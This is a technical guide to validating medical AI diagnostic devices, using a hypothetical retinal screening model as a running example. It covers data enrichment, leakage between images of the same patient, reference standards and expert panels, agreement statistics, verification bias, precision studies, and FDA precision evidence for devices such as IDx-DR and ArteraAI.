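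A consecutive series has the right mix of easy and difficult cases and the right share of disease, but it is slow to collect. With one diseased patient in ten, the maker of the retinal model needs about 1,000 patients to obtain 100 with disease. An enriched set of 100 patients with disease and 100 without would need only a fifth as many patients, but it would include 100 healthy patients instead of about 900.

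Enrichment raises the positive predictive value, so the value measured in an enriched set does not apply to the clinic. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, a device tested on 100 patients with the disease and 100 without would correctly refer 90 and wrongly refer 15, so 86% of its referrals would be right. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, only 40% would be right. The maker can calculate the clinical value from the sensitivity and specificity if it knows what share of the clinic's patients have the disease.

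A wrong disease spectrum is more dangerous because it changes sensitivity itself. Suppose the device detects 80% of early disease and 97% of advanced disease. In the intended population, where 70% of the patients who need referral have early disease, its sensitivity is 85%. If the maker fills the enriched set from hospital eye clinics and only 35% of the cases are early, measured sensitivity is 91%. A maker that enriches should therefore include early and advanced cases in the proportions expected in the intended population, or report results for each separately.

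The healthy half of the set needs the same care, because patients with cataracts or old scars are harder to classify than people with perfect eyes, and leaving them out makes specificity look too high.

Excluding poor images has a similar effect. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of AI for dental X-rays, found that nearly all the studies it covered left out low-quality images, which made their test cases easier than those in routine practice. Homeyer and colleagues would remove only images outside the intended use and keep the artefacts and oddities that laboratories produce.

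Enriching the validation data with rare cases is still useful. Homeyer and colleagues warn that a model can perform well on average but much worse in a rare subset, with differences that can exceed 20%. A consecutive series of 1,000 patients may contain only two or three with a rare form of the disease. The maker can use the consecutive series for the main result and analyse an added set of rare cases separately.

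### New patients or archived cases

In a prospective study, the maker writes the plan, then enrols patients as they arrive. Chen and colleagues consider this the best way to collect clinical data. For the retinal device, clinic staff would take the photographs under ordinary conditions, so the maker would also learn how often staff fail to get a usable one. Such a study takes time and money because the maker has to train staff, obtain consent and wait for enough patients with disease.

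Archived photographs are available immediately, and the patients' later history may already be on file, but the photographs were collected for another purpose. Homeyer and colleagues warn that such data sets are likely to have selection bias that is difficult to adjust for. For example, if nurses deleted blurred photographs and took new ones, the archive contains only the clear photographs, and no analysis can recover the deleted ones.

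If a prospective study is not feasible, Chen and colleagues recommend a prospective-retrospective design, in which the maker samples an archive as if it were enrolling new patients. The maker sets the sampling rule before anyone sees the results. For example, the maker of the retinal model might include every adult with diabetes who had routine screening at clinics P, Q and R between 1 January and 30 June 2025, whatever the quality of the photograph. This prevents the maker from picking favourable cases or dropping difficult ones, but the sample will still lack any photographs the clinics didn't save.

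### Keeping the data closed until the test

Good cases lose their value once developers have learned from them. The FDA draft and Chen and colleagues describe largely the same safeguards, which a maker could apply in this order:

1. The maker assigns whole patients, and preferably whole clinics, to development or validation before anyone crops, copies or standardises an image.
2. Someone outside the development team stores the validation data, controls access and keeps a log. The FDA asks the maker to describe these controls.
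3. Statisticians write the study protocol and the analysis plan. These fix the selection of cases, the sample size, the main measure, the performance goal and the treatment of missing or ungradable cases.
4. The developers lock the whole device as it will go on sale, including the quality check and the 0.50 threshold. They do this before anyone collects or opens the validation data.
5. The study team masks the people involved. Those who run the device don't know the patients' true diagnoses, and those who establish the diagnoses don't know the device's output.
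6. The statisticians carry out the planned analysis and report every departure from the plan.

Masking matters most when the diagnosis requires judgment. A specialist who knows the device advised referral may search longer for a faint haemorrhage and find one, which raises the device's measured accuracy even though its output has not changed.

The lock is meant to keep the team from adjusting the model after a disappointing result. Suppose sensitivity just misses its goal and the team notices that a threshold of 0.45 would have met it. If the team moves the threshold, it has used the validation data for tuning, and the maker needs data from new patients to test the revised device. To rule out such adjustments, the FDA asks which version of the model the maker tested and how it differs from the version for sale. It also expects a justification for any repeated test.

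Homeyer and colleagues say that developers should evaluate a given product only once on a given test set, a rule that causes difficulties when a maker later updates the device. Ideally, they say, the test set would stay unpublished and an independent body would run the evaluation. They also recommend hashing, or computing a short code from the contents of each file. An auditor can use the codes to confirm that the files have not changed, without seeing any patient's data.

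### Leakage between images of the same patient

The best-known leak comes from splitting the data by image instead of by patient. Suppose clinics take four photographs of each patient and the team randomly assigns a fifth of all photographs to the test set. More than 99% of the test photographs will then show a patient who also appears in the training set. A network that has memorised the pattern of a patient's blood vessels along with the label can give the right answer without detecting signs of disease.

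This is easy to overlook when one specimen yields many images. A popular malaria data set contains 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patient slides, or roughly 140 per slide. According to *MalariaNet* (2026), researchers usually split it at random by cell, although every file name includes the slide's identifier, so they could split it by slide without new data. In the dental review, only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they had split by patient.

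Measured accuracy can be much higher when scans from the same person appear in both the training and evaluation sets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025), a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues split one set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when they split the scans by slice, so that one person's slices could be in both sets, and 66% when they kept each person's slices in a single set. Only 2 of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for credible results.

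*More slices, less truth* (2022) found that published accuracy in heart MRI is usually above 95% when test images are chosen at random, and between 60% and 90% when the test patients are separate from the training patients. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on brain scans because the papers also differ in their data and models.

*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) separates the effect of copied images from that of shared patients. The researchers trained the same models on the same brain MRI images, first with a leaky split and then with a clean one. In one set of tests they kept a network's image features fixed and trained only the final classifier, using several types. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points with the clean split:

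| Link between test image and training data in the leaky split | Fall in accuracy with the clean split |
|---|---|
| A copy of the image | 3.9 to 9.6 points |
| Another image of the same patient, but no copy | 2.3 to 6.9 points |
| No detected link (750 images) | No consistent change |

The last row is the most convincing part of the experiment, because if the clean split had produced worse models, accuracy would have fallen on the unlinked images too.

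Leakage also distorted the comparison between models. A hybrid quantum-classical network lost 5.2 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.8), while the accuracy of the conventional network it was meant to beat barely changed. A team that compares models on leaky data may therefore choose the wrong one.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers put the inflation at less than half a point. They later explained that this was wrong because they had compared leaked test images with clean ones from different sources. Their search for duplicates had also been incomplete, which shows that even a team looking for leakage can miss most of it.

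### Finding other leaks

A review of AI for Alzheimer's disease, *Conventional machine learning and deep learning in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging* (2023), lists four main causes of leakage. A team may split the data incorrectly, split them only after augmentation, start from a model whose training data overlap with the team's own data, or have no independent test set.

| Form of leakage | How to detect it |
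|---|---|
| One patient on both sides | Match patient identifiers across the sets, then names and birth dates, in case someone has two identifiers |
| Copies of one image under different names | Compare file hashes, then search for near-identical images, because resizing a picture changes its hash |
| Altered copies made before the split | Trace each augmented image to its original and check the order of the steps in the code |
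| Standardisation or choice of features based on all the data | Repeat these steps with the training data alone and see whether the result changes |
| Pre-training on the validation images | Compare the validation set with the list of images behind the foundation model |
| Settings chosen on the validation data | Read the access log and the record of every test run |

Public data sets deserve particular suspicion, even if they come with an official split. One version of a widely used collection of OCT images, which show the retina in cross-section, had a 92% overlap between its training and test sets. A later version had no overlap, and *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) reports lower performance with that version. Homeyer and colleagues advise against using public challenge data for the final test, because developers may already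 have used them, perhaps unknowingly through pre-training. If the maker of a foundation model won't disclose its training images, a device maker can avoid overlap by testing on photographs taken after the model's release.

A validation set can pass all these checks and still share a shortcut with the training data. Homeyer and colleagues describe how to look for one by removing the obvious signs of disease from the images and training a simple model on what remains. The retinal team could black out the retina and leave only the border of each photograph. If the simple model still predicts disease better than chance, something other than the disease distinguishes the patients who have it from those who don't.

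## Establishing the correct answer for each case

Before the maker can score the device on its validation photographs, someone has to establish which patients have the disease. If this answer, called the reference standard, is wrong for a patient, the maker will count a correct result from the device as an error, or an error as correct.

### Choosing a reference standard

The reference standard has to fit the clinical task, and every option misses something.

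| Reference standard | Suitable tasks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or laboratory test | Diseases defined by changes in tissue or blood, such as cancer | Disease outside the sample; patients whom nobody had a reason to biopsy |
| Follow-up over time | Predicting events; checking that patients with a negative result stayed well | Patients who drop out; disease that went away, or that began after the test |
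| Panel of experts | Findings defined by their appearance; conditions with no single definitive test | Whatever the experts' material doesn't show; mistakes that experts have in common |
| Another device | Disease that a better scan shows more fully | The other device's own blind spots; patients who can't have the scan |

Pathologists can disagree even about a biopsy. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in which pathologists agreed only moderately. Hospital wards treat so many conditions that no single test covers them all, so *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used pairs of senior specialists, who reviewed each case separately and then agreed on a diagnosis.

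In dentistry, the choice of reference standard can matter a lot. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI for detecting inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In a study of human cadavers that used tissue samples as the standard, readers had a sensitivity of 27% with a single digital X-ray and 89% with a three-dimensional scan. Yet 33 of the 44 AI studies in the review took a human reading of the model's own input image as the correct answer, and another did not disclose its standard.

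In eye research, too, experienced graders typically decide the correct answer by reading the same image as the device, according to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers 167 data sets used to test such products. Only a small subset of these data sets relied on an eye examination or a more thorough imaging protocol.

Experts can set the correct answer by reading the same image as the device if the maker claims only that the device finds what an expert would see in it. The maker of the retinal device claims more than this, that the device identifies patients who need referral. Swelling at the centre of the retina can be hard to see in a flat photograph, so a better standard would add an OCT scan and an examination by a specialist.

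### Running an expert panel

Suppose the maker of the retinal device can't obtain those for every patient, so it appoints a panel of, say, three retina specialists from different hospitals who had no part in developing the device. A written grading protocol specifies which signs require referral, what else the specialists may look at besides the photograph, and what to do if they can't decide. Each specialist then grades every photograph alone, without seeing the device's output or the other specialists' grades.

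In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees independently graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a five-step scale. The researchers mixed in ten borderline images so that the graders would not think only in terms of yes or no. If all three grades fell on the same side of the line between healthy and diseased, the researchers accepted that answer. They took the remaining images to a meeting, which had no fixed rule for settling disagreements. Images with identical sets of independent grades sometimes received different final grades.

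A majority vote is more consistent but discards information about how much the experts agreed. Lionetti and colleagues point out that an image that six of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one that all ten call positive. A senior adjudicator doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the adjudicator's label is another expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided differently.

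Some of the eye studies had a single grader and adjudicated only the cases in which the grader and the device disagreed, so cases that both got wrong were never re-examined. This favours the device, because each review either keeps the grader's label or changes it to match the device's. Measured sensitivity and specificity can therefore rise but not fall.

### Measuring agreement

If most patients are healthy, two graders who refer hardly anyone will agree on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

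κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each says "refer". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two graders each refer 100 of 1,000 patients. They agree on referring 70 and clearing 870, which is 94% of the patients. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

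Kappa can look very low for rare conditions. If each grader refers only 40 patients and they have 10 in common, they still agree on 94% of cases, but kappa drops to 0.22. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.93 or 0.94 in both examples. Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more graders.

The maker can measure a grader's consistency by showing them the same photographs again some weeks later. Individual labels can change even when the averages stay stable. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares readers' labels for the same breast tissue under two annotation conditions. Readers agreed with the AI about 55% of the time under both conditions, yet 1,018 of 5,188 paired labels (19.6%) changed between them. The agreement rate stayed stable because the changes in the two directions almost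 cancelled out.

Good agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since all the graders may miss what the image doesn't show. A maker can also inflate agreement by choosing its graders after they have labeled the images. *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding* reduced its panel of five surgeons to the three most consistent. The average overlap between the areas that the surgeons outlined rose from 0.66 to 0.78, but that doesn't show that the outlines became more correct.

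### What the FDA asks makers to report

The FDA's draft guidance asks for the following information about the reference standard:

- how the maker established it, and how uncertain it is
- how the maker dealt with cases in which the result was equivocal or missing
- the grading protocol, and what information the clinicians received
- the number of clinicians, their qualifications, the masking arrangements and the way the maker combined their answers
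- the variation within and between clinicians, and whether it is within commonly accepted limits for the task.

Many cases can be equivocal. The knee panel graded 23 of its 50 images as doubtful disease. Leaving out such cases makes the test easier, so Baltay and colleagues analysed their results in three ways: without the doubtful images, with all of them counted as healthy, and with all of them counted as diseased.

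In the experiment, 51 secondary-school students read the X-rays with and without help from an AI model. When their answers were scored against the labels of the public database that supplied the images, AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Against the panel's labels for the 27 clear images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. It was also not significant when the doubtful images were included, whichever way they were counted. The panel's labels were not necessarily better than the database's, since its members agreed little with one another (Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18 on the full scale).

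The model's accuracy also changed, from 70% on all 50 images when scored against the database labels to 77.8% on the 27 clear images when scored against the panel's labels. But 21 of those 27 images showed disease, so answering "disease" every time would also have scored 77.8%.

### How errors in the reference change the result

Suppose a device has a true sensitivity of 92% and a true specificity of 90%. The maker tests it on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease, using a reference standard with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The reference's errors are independent of the device's, so among patients with the same true condition, the device is equally accurate whether the reference is right or wrong.

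| Reference result | True condition | Patients | Device gives the same result as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Disease | 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 | 900 × 0.92 = 828 |
| Positive | No disease | 9,000 × 0.05 = 450 | 450 × 0.10 = 45 |
| Negative | Disease | 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 | 100 × 0.08 = 8 |
| Negative | No disease | 9,000 × 0.95 = 8,550 | 8,550 × 0.90 = 7,695 |

The apparent sensitivity is (828 + 45) / (900 + 450) = 873/1,350, or 64.7%. The apparent specificity is (8 + 7,695) / (100 + 8,550) = 7,703/8,650, or 89.1%.

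Sensitivity falls by 27 points because a third of the patients whom the reference labels as diseased are healthy, and the device correctly classifies most of them as negative. The cases that the reference misses have little effect on apparent sensitivity. If the reference still missed 10% of diseased patients but never gave a false positive, the apparent sensitivity would be exactly 92%. For a disease that few patients have, the maker should therefore look first for a reference with very high specificity.

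### Shared errors

A device can look better than it is if it shares the reference's errors, whereas independent errors make it look worse. For example, if the mistakes of the same device and reference coincide as far as possible, the 80 diseased patients whom the device misses are all among the 100 whom the reference misses, and the device refers all 450 healthy patients whom the reference wrongly calls diseased.

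| | True value | Apparent value, independent errors | Apparent value, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Specificity | 90% | 89.1% | 94.6% |

Real devices usually fall in between. Errors coincide when the panel reads the same poor image as the device, because neither can detect what the image doesn't show. They also coincide when the experts who set the standard labelled the training data. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the standard. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients, a model that also underdiagnoses it will appear accurate for that group, a danger that *TRIAGE* describes.

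The device's errors can also enter the reference standard directly if its own output helps determine the correct answer. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of animal X-rays for taking the majority opinion as the correct answer and counting the AI's output among the votes.

Alkhattab and Bokhary found two evaluations of one family of commercial dental software. The software's sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when measured against the readings of two specialists who examined three-dimensional scans without seeing the software's output. The evaluations also differed in size and patients, so the choice of reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

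### Changing the panel

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) changed only the experts while keeping the recordings and the model the same. The model is designed to detect prolonged or very frequent seizures in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Five to seven experts independently read 604 recordings, with no information about the patients.

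By majority vote of all the experts, 8 recordings were positive, and the AI detected 7 of them, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The researchers then formed every possible panel of three from the five experts who had read all the recordings, and used the answer that at least two of the three gave. The number of positive recordings ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the panel. When the researchers repeatedly sampled these panels, the AI's median sensitivity was 71.4%, although its output had not changed. Its specificity stayed close to 94%, because every panel judged nearly all the recordings negative.

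Some of this instability arises because there were only 8 positive cases, so each one counts for 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also couldn't tell which panel was right, because they had no later information about the patients. Employees of the device's maker co-wrote the paper, but the finding is awkward for the maker as well as for its critics, because a company that had hired only three of these experts would have published one of these results without knowing about the others.

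A test set full of cases that experts disagree on can make a weak model appear as accurate as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues used chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared the majority label with the answers of three other radiologists. These three matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when they had split three to two. AI models that did much worse than the radiologists on some clear findings did about as well on the disputed ones. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement.

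### Verification bias

When the definitive test is invasive or expensive, doctors rarely order it for patients who screen negative. If the model's maker counts only patients who had the definitive test, the maker introduces verification bias.

Of the 10,000 patients above, the device refers 920 with the disease and 900 without. It clears 80 with the disease and 8,100 without. If only referred patients get the definitive test, the maker can calculate the positive predictive value, 920/1,820 or 50.5%, but has no information about missed cases. If one in ten of the cleared patients also gets the test, the maker will find about 8 missed cases and 810 patients without the disease. A naive calculation then gives a sensitivity of 920/928, or 99.1%, and a specificity of 810/1,710, or 47.4%.

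The maker can correct this by counting each verified negative ten times, which restores 92% and 90%. The correction assumes that the maker chose at random which negatives to verify. If doctors tested the patients who had symptoms, multiplying the 8 missed cases by ten would overestimate the number missed. The corrected sensitivity is also uncertain because it depends heavily on those 8 patients.

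A related problem arises when patients get different reference tests. *A pretreatment multiphasic CT-based decision-support model* evaluates a model that distinguishes a childhood liver cancer from a benign growth. Specificity was 89.3% in the 28 benign cases diagnosed from tissue and 100% in the 14 diagnosed from images and clinical findings. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, but doctors may also have taken tissue from the patients who were harder to diagnose. Reporting specificity separately for each group lets a reviewer see the difference.

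### When no single standard is good enough

A composite standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. Suppose a device with a true sensitivity of 92% is compared against two reference tests, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and with independent errors. If patients count as diseased when either test is positive, the device's apparent sensitivity is 53.5%. If both tests must be positive, it is 89.8%. The stricter rule gives a closer estimate here because it removes nearly all the reference tests' false positives, but this advantage depends on the disease being uncommon and on the two tests making different mistakes. The device's own output must not be part of the composite standard.

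A latent class model treats the true condition as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Three yes/no tests give eight possible combinations of results, and so seven independent proportions. These are just enough to estimate the three sensitivities, the three specificities and the share of patients with the disease. But the standard version assumes that the tests' errors are independent, and with three tests the maker has no data left to check this. If two tests rely on the same photograph, the model may count their shared errors as correct results.

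The most modest solution is to report agreement instead of accuracy. Positive percent agreement is the share of reference-positive patients whom the device also classifies as positive, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives. They are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, so the 64.7% above would be correct as a figure for positive percent agreement. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that judge medical answers, recommends these measures where no independent standard was set in advance, and warns that predictive values can't then be estimated. Reporting agreement doesn't require assuming that the reference is correct, but a maker that reports it can't claim to have shown that the device detects the disease.

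### Predictions with no reference standard

All these methods assume that the patient either has the condition or doesn't, even if nobody can be sure which. Chen and colleagues end their paper with a harder case, a model that continuously monitors very ill patients and warns when one will soon need critical care. They list it among future challenges and offer no solution.

The maker of a model that warns of patient deterioration could count a warning as correct if the patient moves to intensive care within, say, twelve hours. But that move also depends on the doctor's judgment and on whether a bed is free. And if staff respond to the warning and the patient recovers on the ward, the warning counts as a false alarm even though it was useful. Running the model with its output hidden from staff prevents this miscounting, but transfers still depend on the doctor's judgment and on free beds.

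The FDA draft says that makers of devices that measure something poorly defined may need evidence of construct validity, meaning that the device measures what it is supposed to. For the warning model, this evidence could be that scores rise as blood pressure falls and drop after successful treatment. A randomised trial could show whether patients do better when staff receive the warnings, but it wouldn't establish which individual warnings were correct.

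## Measuring precision: repeatability and reproducibility

A precision study needs no reference standard. The manufacturer measures the same patients several times and checks how much the results differ. The patients' condition only has to stay the same between measurements.

Most diagnostic models give the same output every time they receive the same file, although devices that generate text may not. If the retinal team ran one photograph through the model five times, it would get five identical scores, which wouldn't show how much scores vary in the clinic. Scores vary when the photograph is retaken. In the earlier example, a nurse photographed one patient five times and got scores between 0.47 and 0.55. The patient may have moved slightly between photographs, or the nurse may have lined up the camera differently.

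### What to repeat, and when

The maker first decides which step to repeat. For the retinal device, staff simply take a new photograph. For software that reads slides of tissue, the maker could start at several points:

| Step repeated | Variation it captures | Variation it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same file again | Software faults | Everything that happens before the file exists |
| Scanning the same glass slide again | Focus, lighting, scanner, operator | Cutting and staining of the tissue |
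| Cutting and staining another slice of the same tissue | Also slice thickness and stain colour | Where the needle entered the organ |
| Taking another biopsy | All of these | Little, but the new sample may contain different tissue, and the procedure can harm the patient |

Homeyer and colleagues list slice thickness and staining solutions among the main technical reasons why tissue images differ. A study that only rescans finished slides does not measure the variation from either, so its results are likely to look better than those of a study that starts with the tissue.

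The maker then decides which conditions to hold constant. For repeatability, one operator takes all the pictures with one camera, usually within a short time. For reproducibility, the maker changes conditions named in advance, such as the operator, the camera or scanner, the day and the site. A reproducibility figure means little without that list, because scores usually vary less between three operators in one clinic than between three hospitals.

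It makes sense to run this study first because twenty patients and three operators can supply the data in a few days. Chen and colleagues add that if the scores vary too much, engineers can still improve the model, and a more consistent model is more likely to succeed in the pivotal study.

If the engineers change the model, the old precision results no longer apply. A maker could therefore run a small study during development and a formal one on the locked device. The patients in the small study then count as development patients, and the maker has to keep them out of the validation data.

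### A worked example

Suppose 20 patients come to a session with three operators, each of whom has their own camera. Every operator takes two photographs of the same eye of every patient. This gives six scores per patient and 120 in total. A variance component model splits each score into three parts:

score = patient's mean + operator-and-camera effect + remaining error

The patient's mean is the average that very many photographs by many operators would give. The operator-and-camera effect is the same for both photographs an operator takes of a patient, while the remaining error differs between them. The design is simple enough for the team to estimate the sizes of this effect and the remaining error by hand.

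1. For each patient and operator, the team takes the difference between the two scores, squares it and halves the result. Scores of 0.52 and 0.58, for example, give 0.06²/2 = 0.0018. The average over all 60 pairs is 0.0016. Its square root, 0.04, is the repeatability standard deviation (SD).
2. For each patient, the team averages each operator's two scores and calculates the variance of the three averages. The mean of this variance over the 20 patients is 0.0017. Part of it is remaining error, because averaging two photographs only halves the error variance, to 0.0008. Subtracting that leaves 0.0009, so the operator-and-camera SD is 0.03.

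Two measurements by different operators differ for both reasons. The variances add up, but the SDs do not:

reproducibility SD = √(0.04² + 0.03²) = √0.0025 = 0.05

The coefficient of variation (%CV) expresses this SD as a percentage of the mean. At a mean score of 0.50, it is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. Chen and colleagues name the SD and the %CV as the key statistics of a precision study, but the %CV can mislead when scores are close to zero. With the same SD of 0.05, a patient with a mean score of 0.10 has a %CV of 50%, even though this patient's score is much less likely to cross the cut-off of 0.50 when the test is repeated.

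The repeatability coefficient is easier to use in a clinic. It is 2.77 times the repeatability SD, which gives 0.11 here. If the same operator photographs an unchanged patient twice, the two scores should differ by less than this 95% of the time. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both scores contain error. If a patient's score rises from 0.40 to 0.48 in a year, the eye may not have changed. With different operators, the corresponding limit is 2.77 × 0.05, or 0.14.

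The estimate of the repeatability SD is more reliable than that of the operator-and-camera SD. It comes from 60 pairs of photographs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.034 to 0.049. But if one camera gives higher scores than another for every patient, the study contains only three observations of how cameras and operators differ, and the interval for the operator-and-camera SD runs from about 0.016 to 0.19. Recruiting more patients would hardly narrow this interval, so the maker needs more operators and cameras.

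The design also can't separate the operator's effect from the camera's, since each operator used only one camera. To find out whether to retrain staff or recalibrate equipment, the maker needs to have every operator use every camera.

### Patients near the cut-off

The clinic sees only "refer" or "no referral", so variation in the score matters when it carries a patient across 0.50. If the errors follow a normal distribution with an SD of 0.05, the risk depends on how far the patient's mean score is from the cut-off:

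| Patient's mean score | Measurements below 0.50 | Two measurements by different operators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.70 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

A mean of 0.55 is one SD above the cut-off, so if the scores are normally distributed, about 16% of them fall below the cut-off. Two measurements disagree when they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, which happens in 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%, of pairs. If the same operator takes both photographs, about 22% of pairs disagree, because the two scores share that operator's effect.

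Overall agreement can hide how often results change for patients near the cut-off. If one of the 20 patients has a mean score of 0.55 and the other 19 are far from the cut-off, pairs of measurements by different operators will agree 98.7% of the time on average. If ten of the 20 had mean scores of 0.55, agreement would be 87% with the same device and operators. A maker's choice of patients can therefore produce almost any agreement rate, even unintentionally. A reader needs to know how many patients were near the cut-off and how often their results changed.

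The variance components can also be used to estimate how much averaging would help. If the device averaged the scores of two photographs taken by the same operator, the patient at 0.55 would fall below the cut-off 11% of the time instead of 16%. If two operators with different cameras took one photograph each, the figure would drop to 8%, because averaging would then reduce both kinds of error. The maker would have to build the averaging rule into the device before locking it.

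### Precision studies in FDA decisions

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, resembles the retinal device and detects diabetic eye disease in photographs taken in primary care. The FDA's 2018 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a precision study of 24 people from the device's accuracy trial, half of them with the disease. Each person went through the full imaging routine ten times, with three operators and two cameras, and the operators were told to leave at least 15 minutes between sessions. For 23 people, all the device's results agreed. For the other person, nine results agreed and one was the opposite. The summary reports overall agreement of 99.6% (234 of 235 results).

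The analysis left out five of the expected 240 results because the device rejected one person's images as ungradable in half the sessions. These rejections also matter to a clinic, because staff have to retest or refer a patient who gets no result. If "no result" counts as an answer, two of the 24 people did not get the same answer every time. The summary doesn't include scores, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 were close to the cut-off.

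Paige Prostate marks the spot most suspicious for cancer on an image of prostate tissue. In its precision study, described in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, an operator scanned 35 slides with cancer and 36 benign slides three times on one scanner. Three operators, each using a different scanner, then scanned every slide once.

| | Cancer slides | Benign slides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results, one scanner | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 102 of 108 (94.4%) |
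| Slides correct on all three scans, one scanner | 34 of 35 (97.1%) | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Correct results, three scanners | 105 of 105 (100%) | 101 of 108 (93.5%) |
| Slides correct on all three scanners | 35 of 35 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |

The software was very consistent on cancer slides, about half of which had tumours of 0.5 mm or less, but less consistent on benign slides. Across the three scanners, it made seven errors on six of the 36 benign slides. It misclassified none of the six on all three scanners, so the result for one benign slide in six depended on which scanner and operator had produced the image. With so few slides, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were correct on all three scanners is wide, from about 68% to 92%.

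This study measured agreement with the diagnosis as well as agreement between scans, so it needed a reference standard. A slide that the software wrongly flags on every scan lowers its agreement with the diagnosis, even though its output for that slide is perfectly repeatable.

ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised on 31 July 2025, estimates the risk that prostate cancer will spread or kill the patient within ten years. It calculates a score from images of the biopsy and uses two cut-offs to divide patients into low, intermediate and high risk. According to the FDA's summary, three US laboratories scanned samples from 52 patients, with one operator and the same model of scanner at each site. Together they scanned each sample 15 times. The maker deliberately included six samples with average scores close to a cut-off.

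The summary gives results for every sample, which makes it unusually informative. The reproducibility %CV of the score was between 0.3% and 6.1%, as the table in Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* shows. All six borderline samples changed risk category at least once, compared with one of the other 46. The table also makes it possible to work out how often a scan agreed with the sample's most common category:

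| Samples | Scans in the sample's most common category |
|---|---|
| 46 not borderline | 687 of 690 (99.6%) |
| 6 borderline | 61 of 90 (67.8%) |
| All 52 | 748 of 780 (95.9%) |

Without the borderline samples, agreement would have been 99.6%, the same figure as for IDx-DR.

A sample could change category between scans even when its %CV was small. One sample had a %CV of 1.2%, but 40% of its scans fell in a different category from the rest because its average score was almost at the cut-off. The sample with the largest %CV, 6.1%, stayed in the intermediate category on all 15 scans. When the device converted that sample's score into a percentage risk of spread, the %CV doubled to 12.3%. %CV values are therefore comparable only between outputs on the same scale.

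The changes often depended on the site. One borderline sample was intermediate on all ten scans at two sites and low on all five at the third. Its SD was 0.001 within a site and 0.010 between sites, so a repeatability study at any one site would have shown perfect agreement. Because each site had its own operator and scanner, the study can't show which of them caused the difference.

For three samples, the estimated between-site SD is exactly zero, but the sites may still have given different scores. Analysts estimate between-site variation by taking the variation in site averages and subtracting the amount that within-site variation alone would produce. If the result is negative, they usually report zero.

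The FDA cleared the company's breast cancer software, which has a similar purpose, on 4 May 2026, according to FDA's *ArteraAI Breast*. Its precision study also took place at three sites but used scanners from two manufacturers, Philips and Leica. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Breast* reports a reproducibility %CV ranging from 0.4% to 8.4%. The top of this range is higher than for the prostate device, but the second make of scanner may not be the reason, because the tissue, model and score also differ.

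### Binding rules and laboratory standards

For some types of device, US law requires evidence of precision. When the FDA classifies a new type of moderate-risk device, it can set special controls, which are conditions that every later device of that type must also meet. Three sets of controls apply to the devices above:

| Regulation | Type of device | Evidence of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 864.3750 | Software that helps pathologists assess images of slides | A study of variation across operators, within and between scanners, and between sites |
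| 21 CFR 864.3755 | Software that predicts the course of a cancer from such images | Data showing "appropriate precision and reproducibility", with details of images, operators and sites |
| 21 CFR 886.1100 | Software that screens retinal images for disease | Clinical data on variation due to the user and the camera |

The requirements for digital pathology are the most detailed. eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* requires makers to use real clinical specimens that cover "the entire spectrum of challenging cases" likely to occur in use, and to assess precision by the agreement between repeated scans. The regulation doesn't specify what share of the slides should be difficult.

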